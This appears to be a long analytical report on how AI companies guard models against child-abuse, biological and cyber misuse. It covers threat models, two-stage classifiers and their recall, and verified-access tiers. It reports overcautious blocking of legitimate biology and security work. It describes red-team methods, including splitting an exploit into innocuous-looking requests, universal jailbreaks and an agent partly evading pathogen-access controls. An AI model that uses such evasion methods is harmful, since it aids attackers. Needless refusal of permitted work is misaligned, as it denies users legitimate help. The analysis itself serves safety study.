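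This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it does not protect anyone until Parliament approves the regulations and the government then authorises each tester. The section also allows tests without requiring them, so a developer that prefers not to know what its model can produce can choose not to apply.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In August 2026, the official text still listed this offence as not in force. Once it is in force, anyone who investigates these models will need the testing defence more, because possessing such a model will be a crime even if the investigator never generates an image.

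OpenAI has proposed that each US state create a "safe harbor" for companies that detect and report abuse, preserve evidence or carry out red-teaming in good faith. It would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. OpenAI also wants the federal government to protect image-based red-teaming, in cooperation with the Department of Justice. Federal protection is needed because a state cannot shield a tester from federal charges.

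OpenAI also wants states to make clear that a deliberate attempt to generate CSAM is a crime, even if a safeguard blocks it. This would let police act against someone who tries hundreds of prompts without success. But a red-teamer does much the same thing, so a state that adopted this proposal without the safe harbour could make even unsuccessful tests legally riskier.

The British system gives the government much more control over who handles illegal images and how they store them. A good-faith defence would let more people test without waiting for approval, but they might learn only in court whether their precautions were sufficient. Because the tests can produce images of real children, prior authorisation seems better, provided the government can approve testers quickly enough to keep up with new models. OpenAI would benefit from the protection it proposes.

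### The Grok case

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users generate sexually explicit images of women and minors, which shows what can happen when an image feature lacks strong controls. In December 2025, Copyleaks, which makes AI-content detection tools, estimated that Grok was creating roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute. The estimate does not separate out images of children.

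In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI and Grok, and the European Union said it was monitoring the social network X's steps to prevent such images. CBS News reported that xAI then announced measures to stop users from creating pictures of people in minimal clothing.

Hash matching could have done little here. When a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a classmate and asks the model to undress her, neither the harmless original nor the new image is in a database. The company has to check the request, the apparent age of the person in the photograph, and the generated image before the user sees it. It can also block requests to undress any real person, as xAI's new measures seem intended to do. This is more reliable than a rule that covers only children, because the system does not have to decide whether someone is 17 or 19.

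The new British offence would probably not apply to a product like Grok, because it covers tools made or adapted to create abuse images. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The EU's new rules are broader in that they also address the harm to adults. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they ban AI-generated intimate imagery as well as child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

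## Biological and chemical misuse: rare cases and broad blocking

Companies can find known child abuse images by matching them against millions of digital fingerprints. They have no such collection for biological and chemical weapons, because confirmed attempts to build these weapons with a chatbot are extremely rare. Instead, they start from a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model, what help that person would need, and where a company could intervene.

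### The threat model

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic consulted outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and concluded that a non-expert's project would take weeks or months and require dozens of questions to the model.

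OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the July 2025 system card for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use tools, gives a similar account. OpenAI and outside experts mapped the stages of a weapons project and looked for critical steps, meaning those where failure would stop or greatly delay the attacker, several types of attacker would face the same problem, and AI would be a central part of the help. OpenAI considered both novices and experts who want to modify a known threat.

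A long project gives the company many chances to notice it. If monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each dangerous exchange, independently of the others, the chance of detecting at least one is about 14 per cent over three exchanges and about 87 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) over 40.

The threat model therefore depends heavily on how much help the attacker needs. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without further help. It left this possibility out of its main analysis because it thinks someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. This assumption is plausible, but if it is wrong, the company would have much less time to notice an attacker, and one success could be catastrophic.

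### What counts as enough protection

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company could not set a numerical target for this because it had no solid statistics on how often people would try to make such weapons or how often they would succeed. Instead, it aimed to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles along them. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required safeguards to work every time or cover every conceivable path.

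The report's main concern is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. Such jailbreaks were widely available before Anthropic added classifiers, and the public demonstration described earlier suggests that they then became much harder to find. The four people who got all eight answers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they each took at least three more hours to get the last one. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained fewer relevant details on average than those from an unguarded model, although participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

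Anthropic added other obstacles around the classifiers:

- **Slower monitoring.** More powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks in stored traffic.
- **Rewards for reporting.** A universal jailbreak could earn up to $26,000. For 50 hours of work, that is $520 an hour.
- **Outside intelligence.** Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys, especially those of organisations exempt from the classifiers.
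- **Rapid repair.** Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers.

In a test of rapid repair, Anthropic had language models write variations on attacks from the first half of an earlier red-teaming exercise and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Creating the new classifier took less than an hour, though putting one into production could take days.

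Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over an eight-week project, that could still be six to eleven days. Attackers who needed help at unpredictable moments would often be blocked, unless they could save their questions for those days. Anthropic says its protection is weaker when an attacker needs little guidance or approaches weapons in a way the company has not focused on.

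Anthropic kept its ASL-3 classifiers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In June, it still counted them among its standard safeguards for recent frontier models, and it added much broader biology and chemistry classifiers for Fable 5. By then, it was also worried about well-resourced attackers.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI based its safeguards for ChatGPT agent on three categories of biological content:

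- **Weaponisation** covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use** covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or releasing an agent that can replicate itself. Vaccine developers may need some of the same help.
- **Low-risk dual use** covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request in the first category and never to give detailed, usable help with dual-use subjects. A separate monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers.

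The monitor uses the two-stage design mentioned earlier. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology. A reasoning model then assigns the biological content to a category, if one applies, and that result determines whether the user may see the answer.

OpenAI published recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of target content the system catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

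| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content, because the reasoning monitor in the second stage checks only what the classifier flags. The classifier's low precision does little harm, since a wrongly flagged conversation about cookery only gets a second check. A mistake by the reasoning monitor matters more because it can block a harmless answer.

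Training alone led the model to respond safely to 87.9 per cent of challenging prompts from biologists trying to get unsafe answers. If the monitor caught the remaining dangerous answers at the rates in the table, and its errors were independent of the model's, dangerous answers to about 2.4 per cent of the prompts would get through. The real figure could be considerably higher, because the three rates come from different tests and a disguised request that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, calls the training and monitor "moderately robust" and warns that sophisticated users may do better than these tests suggest.

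FAR.AI, an outside testing organisation, spent 40 hours attacking the system and found three partial weaknesses, none of which overcame every layer. It thought the defence relied too heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools. The UK's AISI found seven universal attacks against early versions, but it had access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI patched all seven.

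In addition to the monitor, automated systems and biothreat experts review accounts and ban users who try to create a biological threat. OpenAI tested this by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. The system put every active tester in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned them all. A real attacker might ask fewer and less obvious questions than someone paid to break the safeguards.

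OpenAI still checks for biological misuse in two steps. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall safety approach as similar to that of earlier GPT-5 models. But the detection rates above apply to the first version, and OpenAI has had more than a year to change the models and fix weaknesses.

### Testing without real cases

Real cases are too rare to train or test a biology classifier on. OpenAI therefore used synthetic labels to test its topic classifier. To test its reasoning monitor, it collected jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, as well as borderline cases, and biology experts labelled each by hand.

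Anthropic combined several substitutes, including two existing test sets: WMDP, which measures knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which contains practical laboratory questions.

| Test of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP | 64.6% |
| VCT | 72.3% |
| Exchanges from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100% |
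| About 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are for WMDP and VCT, which omit the most hazardous information, so Anthropic did not expect or want to block every question. The 99.7 per cent figure shows that the classifiers recognise known disguises, but it comes from only 25 underlying questions and provides little evidence about other subjects.

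If the same experts define the threat model, guide the training examples and write the test, they may overlook the same attack route each time. The classifier would then score well on the test but miss an attacker who took that route. A broad rule provides some protection because it blocks the surrounding subject as well as the specific requests the experts imagined.

The other reason for broad rules is the imbalance between the two kinds of mistake. Let M be the damage from answering a harmful request, F the cost of blocking a harmless one, and p the chance that a request is harmful. Blocking does less expected damage if:

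p > F / (F + M)

If M is a million times F, a company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That could include a large part of professional virology. But nobody knows p or M, and a company that assumes extreme values can justify blocking almost anything. F also includes both the user's irritation and the possible loss of vaccines or medicines that some of the blocked work could have led to.

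Anthropic's examples of such work include live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom.

### What broad blocking costs biologists

Fable 5 at first sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. The August 2026 classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

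When Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from the company's Mythos and Opus models, life-science research tasks were still blocked in its most capable model. Outside biologists therefore could not use the same model to repeat the results.

Anthropic later created a verification programme for life scientists, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, from November 2026, lists the company's newest model as available to vetted researchers. The page also shows roughly how much the safeguards limit other users. On a test of agentic scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, a small difference across this mixture of scientific tasks.

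Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per cent. A biologist would therefore lose little on this test by using an unrestricted Opus instead of Mythos. The page gives no score for Fable 5.2 and does not show how Opus performs with the safeguards that ordinary users face.

Earlier tests also found many false positives in advanced biology. When Anthropic tried its rapid-repair method in 2025, the classifier's false-positive rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. At OpenAI, red-teamers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent was unnecessarily cautious in safe biological conversations.

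In June 2026, an anonymous biologist writing for Cremieux argued in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that restrictions like Fable's could block coursework and questions about personal health. The biologist also feared that Anthropic's warnings would lead governments to restrict biotechnology itself. This is one person's opinion from before the August changes, and the prediction about governments is speculative. But the complaint about everyday questions was sound, since Anthropic later corrected much of that problem.

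None of this evidence measures delays to research. Anthropic's 85 per cent figure counts a fallback that delays a student by a minute the same as one that makes a laboratory abandon a promising drug. To compare the harm of broad blocking with its benefit, a company would need to find out whether blocked researchers rephrased the question, used another model or gave up.

### Measures outside the model service

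The Frontier Model Forum separates measures against biological misuse according to where they operate.

| Where the measure operates | Examples | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | Removing dangerous biology from training data; training the model to refuse | Useful and harmful knowledge overlap; further training can undo refusals |
| In the service around it | Classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access | Attackers can divide requests between conversations or accounts; some researchers are blocked |
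| Outside the AI company | Screening DNA orders, checking buyers of sensitive materials, overseeing automated laboratories, export controls | Rules and enforcement differ between suppliers and countries |

DNA synthesis screening is especially important because it can stop a design from becoming physical material. Companies that make DNA or RNA to order compare each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. They also check who the customer is, whether they belong to a legitimate institution, and what the material is for. If an order looks dangerous, the company can refuse it.

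This protection works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. It therefore still helps after a jailbreak, the theft of model weights or the release of an equally capable model without safeguards. The Forum expects the last problem to grow as capable models become cheaper to train.

Suppose AI safeguards stop 90 per cent of attackers and DNA screening stops 90 per cent of the rest. Only 1 per cent would get past both. But if attackers can find a supplier that does not screen, 10 per cent would get through. The Forum noted in July 2025 that screening was not required by law and that some suppliers did not do it. Screening databases may also miss some dangerous sequences.

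AI can also weaken these outside measures. OpenAI classes requests for help evading DNA screening as weaponisation, which the model should always refuse. SecureBio gave a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards a simulated task that involved getting around an established control on access to pathogens, and the agent partly succeeded. The two layers are therefore less independent than the calculation assumes, and suppliers have to test their screening against people who use AI.

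AI companies can help by telling suppliers about the methods they see attackers try and by building better screening tools. But DNA screening offers no protection against most chemical weapons, for which controls on the sale and export of materials and equipment matter much more.

### How much risk there is to prevent

The best direct evidence so far for doubting the danger is a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, which used AI models from mid-2025. On the trial's main outcome, novices with AI did not do significantly better than those without it. The trial tests practical ability better than a written exam would, because laboratory work requires skills beyond giving correct answers.

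A trial can find no statistically significant difference even when AI has an important effect. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices could complete a difficult task without AI and 10 per cent could with it. A trial with two groups of about 76 people would detect this doubling no more than about one time in five. The trial's result therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but they could still provide a modest one.

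AI may help novices most with planning on paper. In a trial by Anthropic, 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. The eight who used an unguarded model produced significantly better plans than the eight who had only the internet. Another eight used a guarded model with an expert-supplied jailbreak and did no better than the internet group. This suggests that the safeguards removed much of the benefit even when the jailbreak worked. But the groups were small, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak weakens the model this much.

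OpenAI's experts saw the same gap between knowledge and practice. They rated ChatGPT agent's answers on many biological tasks as close to an expert's, but found errors that could delay someone with some experience by months. They thought the main danger came from a resourceful novice who kept trying. We would learn little about such a person from a trial of ordinary novices over a fixed period.

The developers' 2026 judgements concern much stronger models. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but called this conclusion "much less clear" than for earlier models. In August, it said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help. The evidence for these judgements seems less certain than the statements themselves. According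 to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment rests largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks, but disclosed no comparable independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The critique also recommends that Anthropic test the model with more computing power, or show how the scores change with it, because too little could make the model look less capable than it is.

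Precaution is reasonable despite this uncertainty. OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, because proof might come only after an attack. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify any particular choice of how broadly to block, and a trial of novices can't test the companies' concern about experts and well-resourced groups.

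We cannot learn from the laboratory trial what 2026 models can do, or from the developers' judgements how often the models' help would lead to success in a laboratory. Neither source shows how many people would try. A larger laboratory trial could fill part of this gap by comparing people with only the internet, people with an unguarded 2026 model and people with the guarded product. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the safeguards achieve, which matters more than the model's ability alone when deciding how broadly to block.

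## Cyber misuse: dual-use requests and verified access

Companies can justify broad blocking in biology because few users need help with dangerous pathogens. Broad blocking works much worse in cybersecurity, where programmers and system administrators do security work every day and often need the same help as an attacker. Companies therefore sort cyber requests more finely and loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

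### Why the text of a request rarely settles the matter

As the login-page example showed, a request may not reveal whether the user has permission. The problem is worst with penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to break in and report how they did it. They need the same commands a thief would use, because a test is only useful if it imitates a real attack. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

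Users can supply this information, but they can also lie, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they claimed to work for a security firm. A contract pasted into the chat would prove little, because Claude cannot contact the client to verify it.

An attacker can also leave out everything suspicious. When testing Claude Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs split its tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix for a flaw, a test of the fix, or a worked example of a documented feature. The testers never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. Anthropic found that its safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim, but its policy allowed the separate pieces. In three sessions, a weaker model then assembled a working exploit from Fable's material. A classifier strict enough to stop this would also have blocked many programmers who ask for the same pieces.

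### How Anthropic sorts cyber tasks

Anthropic cannot see a user's intent, so it sorts tasks largely by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the sorting as a way to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a request. The table shows how Anthropic intended the classifiers to treat each group in July 2026.

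| Group | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
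| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Monitoring applies on top of this sorting, so a request that the classifier allows can still contribute to a later investigation.

Even the prohibited group includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network, but it blocks both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

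The line between the two dual-use groups was harder to draw because it depended on what other models could do. The rule was sensible in principle, since withholding help that an attacker can get elsewhere achieves little. But a classifier had to judge how difficult a flaw was to find before anyone had found it, and the right answer could change whenever a competitor released a better model.

Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule. Fable 5.1, like Claude Opus 5 before it, lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks such searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. A company usually has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the binary.

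This rule is easier to apply because the classifier can detect what kind of file it has received. But attackers can use this permission too, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, which runs inside many commercial products. The rule also blocks some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a medical device but has only the binary because the manufacturer keeps the source code secret.

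### What the classifiers catch and what they block by mistake

Like Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards have two stages, a probe followed by a language model. Anthropic trained the system on harmful cyber exchanges, versions of those exchanges disguised with jailbreaks, and attacks invented by automated red-teamers. The training gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents, because these make widespread abuse possible.

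Anthropic measured what share of harmful examples the classifiers flagged in the prohibited and high-risk groups, and Fable 5.1 reached the maximum score. The classifiers also triggered consistently in every test of cyber ability, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place, and Fable with the classifiers on scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

With the safeguards switched off, the underlying model wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against a version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic still places the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers help with known attack methods under human direction. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods, and Anthropic says this model is getting closer to it.

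A classifier that blocked everything would also get full marks for coverage, so the false positives matter just as much. Anthropic measured them on two samples of real traffic:

- **Searches for vulnerabilities.** Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5 and about as many as Opus 5.
- **Defensive coding.** Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

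Both samples have weaknesses. Anthropic drew the vulnerability searches from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, so the sample leaves out any the probes missed. A language model decided which coding sessions were purely defensive, and it had the same problem as the classifier. If an attacker gave a convincing cover story, the model could have counted the session as defensive and recorded a correct block as a mistake.

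Fable 5.1 clearly flagged some requests by mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes a simple request to log in to a cloud server, which Fable 5.1 treated as high-risk and passed to Opus 4.8, although Fable had set up the account. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60 per cent fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. They still block penetration testing and exploit writing.

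In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi defended the false positives at Fable's launch. He argued that users who disliked being sent to Opus in 5 per cent of cases would otherwise have had to use it all the time, because Anthropic was never going to release Fable without safeguards. This was a good argument in June, but it became weaker for security work once Anthropic released Opus 5, which blocks less defensive coding and is newer than the model that answers Fable's blocked cyber requests. Anthropic recommended Opus 5 with verified access for security work that Fable 5.1 would not do.

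### The suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme called Project Glasswing. When it later expanded the programme, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities. On 9 June it decided that its safeguards were ready and released Fable 5 to the public, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards.

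Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls on both models.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic's account of the order, which arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's script, which called Fable 5 every minute, lost access about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

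Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable's cyber capabilities had alarmed the Trump administration. Concern was reasonable, because only the safeguards kept the public from using capabilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. Someone who found a small gap in those safeguards might also be able to widen it, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done with its own Fable jailbreak.

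Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

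This is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what someone could have obtained with the technique, because the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. To settle that question, testers would have needed to try the technique on flaws that weaker models could not find.

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a set of US organisations whose identities the company already knew. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier described earlier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

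The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its approval carries some weight, but the quoted wording is Anthropic's. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

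Ordinary users bore much of the cost of the extra false positives, and some complained within days that Fable had become worse.

Two months later, Anthropic let every Fable 5.1 user do much of what had caused the alarm. Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 24 code files with known flaws, and the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic now permits both but still blocks working exploits. The change suggests that the July classifier was stricter than necessary, at least for source code.

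### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of an expert or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
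- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps secret, scores 0.

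The total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, for example, or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

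Mitchell reports that Anthropic's examples range from a harmless database attack found in common tutorials, at the bottom of the scale, to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, at the top.

#### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in an open-source logging component used by many Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines two cases in which a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw, one at a time when no other tool could and one today.

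| Measure | Before disclosure | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Very high, because no other tool or model could find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, more if it finds others | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the effort and prompting skill required | Not needed |
| Discoverability | Depends on how easily attackers can get the technique | Not needed |
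| Level | Set by the total, and assessors could raise it | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed.

The total before disclosure could vary widely. Suppose every measure runs from 0 to 4, the capability gain is 4, and the technique finds only Log4Shell. If the jailbreak is a simple prompt that anyone can copy from the internet, the total is 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12. If it is secret and takes great skill to use, the total is 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, even though the attacker gets the same flaw. The power to raise the level is therefore essential. Anthropic's examples of when to use it include a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, as Log4Shell was in 2021.

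The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what attackers can get elsewhere. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models will therefore be rated as less severe. This is a fair measure of the extra risk from one jailbreak, but it could let the least careful developer set the standard for all of them.

The scale would have focused the argument over Fable 5 on a specific question that testers could answer, although it would not have ended the argument. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique gave attackers no capability gain and would score CJS-0. The government could have replied that nobody had tried the technique on harder code.

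#### Whether the scale could serve biology

Anthropic designed the scale for cyber. Its discoverability measure would work equally well in biology, since anyone can copy a jailbreak from a public forum whatever its subject. The other measures would need new definitions.

In cyber, testers can measure how much capability a model adds by giving a weaker model the same code and seeing whether it finds the same flaw. In biology, the risk depends on whether someone could succeed in a laboratory, and nobody can safely test that with a real weapon. A company could compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of weaker models, but a more detailed answer may not be more useful to a novice.

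Breadth could also be a misleading measure of biological risk. A jailbreak that works against many targets lets a cyberattacker repeat an attack at scale, but someone making a biological weapon has to finish only one project, so help with a single critical step could matter more than help with ten easy ones. Ease of weaponisation would have to cover materials and laboratory skill as well as prompting, because a person still has to grow a pathogen, whereas an AI agent can run the malware it writes.

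The rule that zero capability gain means CJS-0 would be the riskiest part to copy into a biological scale. Once a software flaw is public, the software's owners can install a fix, so rediscovering the flaw usually becomes less dangerous. Publishing a method for making a pathogen has no such benefit. A jailbreak that only gathers published information could score zero and still save a novice months of reading. A biological scale should therefore count time saved, and its worked examples would probably have to stay secret.

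### The same model with different safeguards

A severity scale helps a company respond to attackers, but it doesn't help penetration testers whose legitimate requests look like attacks. Verified access addresses this by checking users outside the conversation. Fable and Mythos are the clearest example, because Anthropic can offer the same model to the public and to vetted users by changing only the safeguards.

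A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for verified access that afternoon, after Anthropic had learned more about the researcher.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 and at first covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

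| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
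| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some activity stays forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic's biology safeguards also still apply to everyone in the programme, including vetted penetration testers.

Anthropic's categories do not always match what users experience. In July, it said that taking malware apart to see how it works counted as benign, but in October it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and included that work in Defense Access. A defender may therefore need to prove who they are to do work that Anthropic did not intend to block.

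Anthropic also offers Mythos through a more limited product. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for people to review, would use the model. Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Anthropic needs to know less about these customers because it limits what they can do with the model.

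Defenders gain moderately from the stronger model. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, a difference of about 150 flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the company's Firefox browser.

### What Anthropic checks

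An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence of competence and authority. A testing firm can show an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own red team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. The US government takes part in these reviews.

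Anthropic can use these checks to establish who the applicant is and whether the work is plausible, but not whether a particular request falls within an authorised test. A certified tester could attack a former employer, and the conversation might look the same as one from their paid work.

Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate permission. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and show the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Such a product could pass access on to people Anthropic has never checked.

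### Stolen credentials

Anthropic verifies the person who applies, but someone else may later use the account. Anyone who steals a verified firm's access key gets looser safeguards without needing a jailbreak, and the firm's good record makes the requests look less suspicious.

Anthropic limits this risk mainly through its login rules. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, which is enough time for a serious intrusion. From that date, Defense Access will ban these keys, as the two higher tiers already do. Customers' software will instead have to prove its identity each time to get short-lived credentials.

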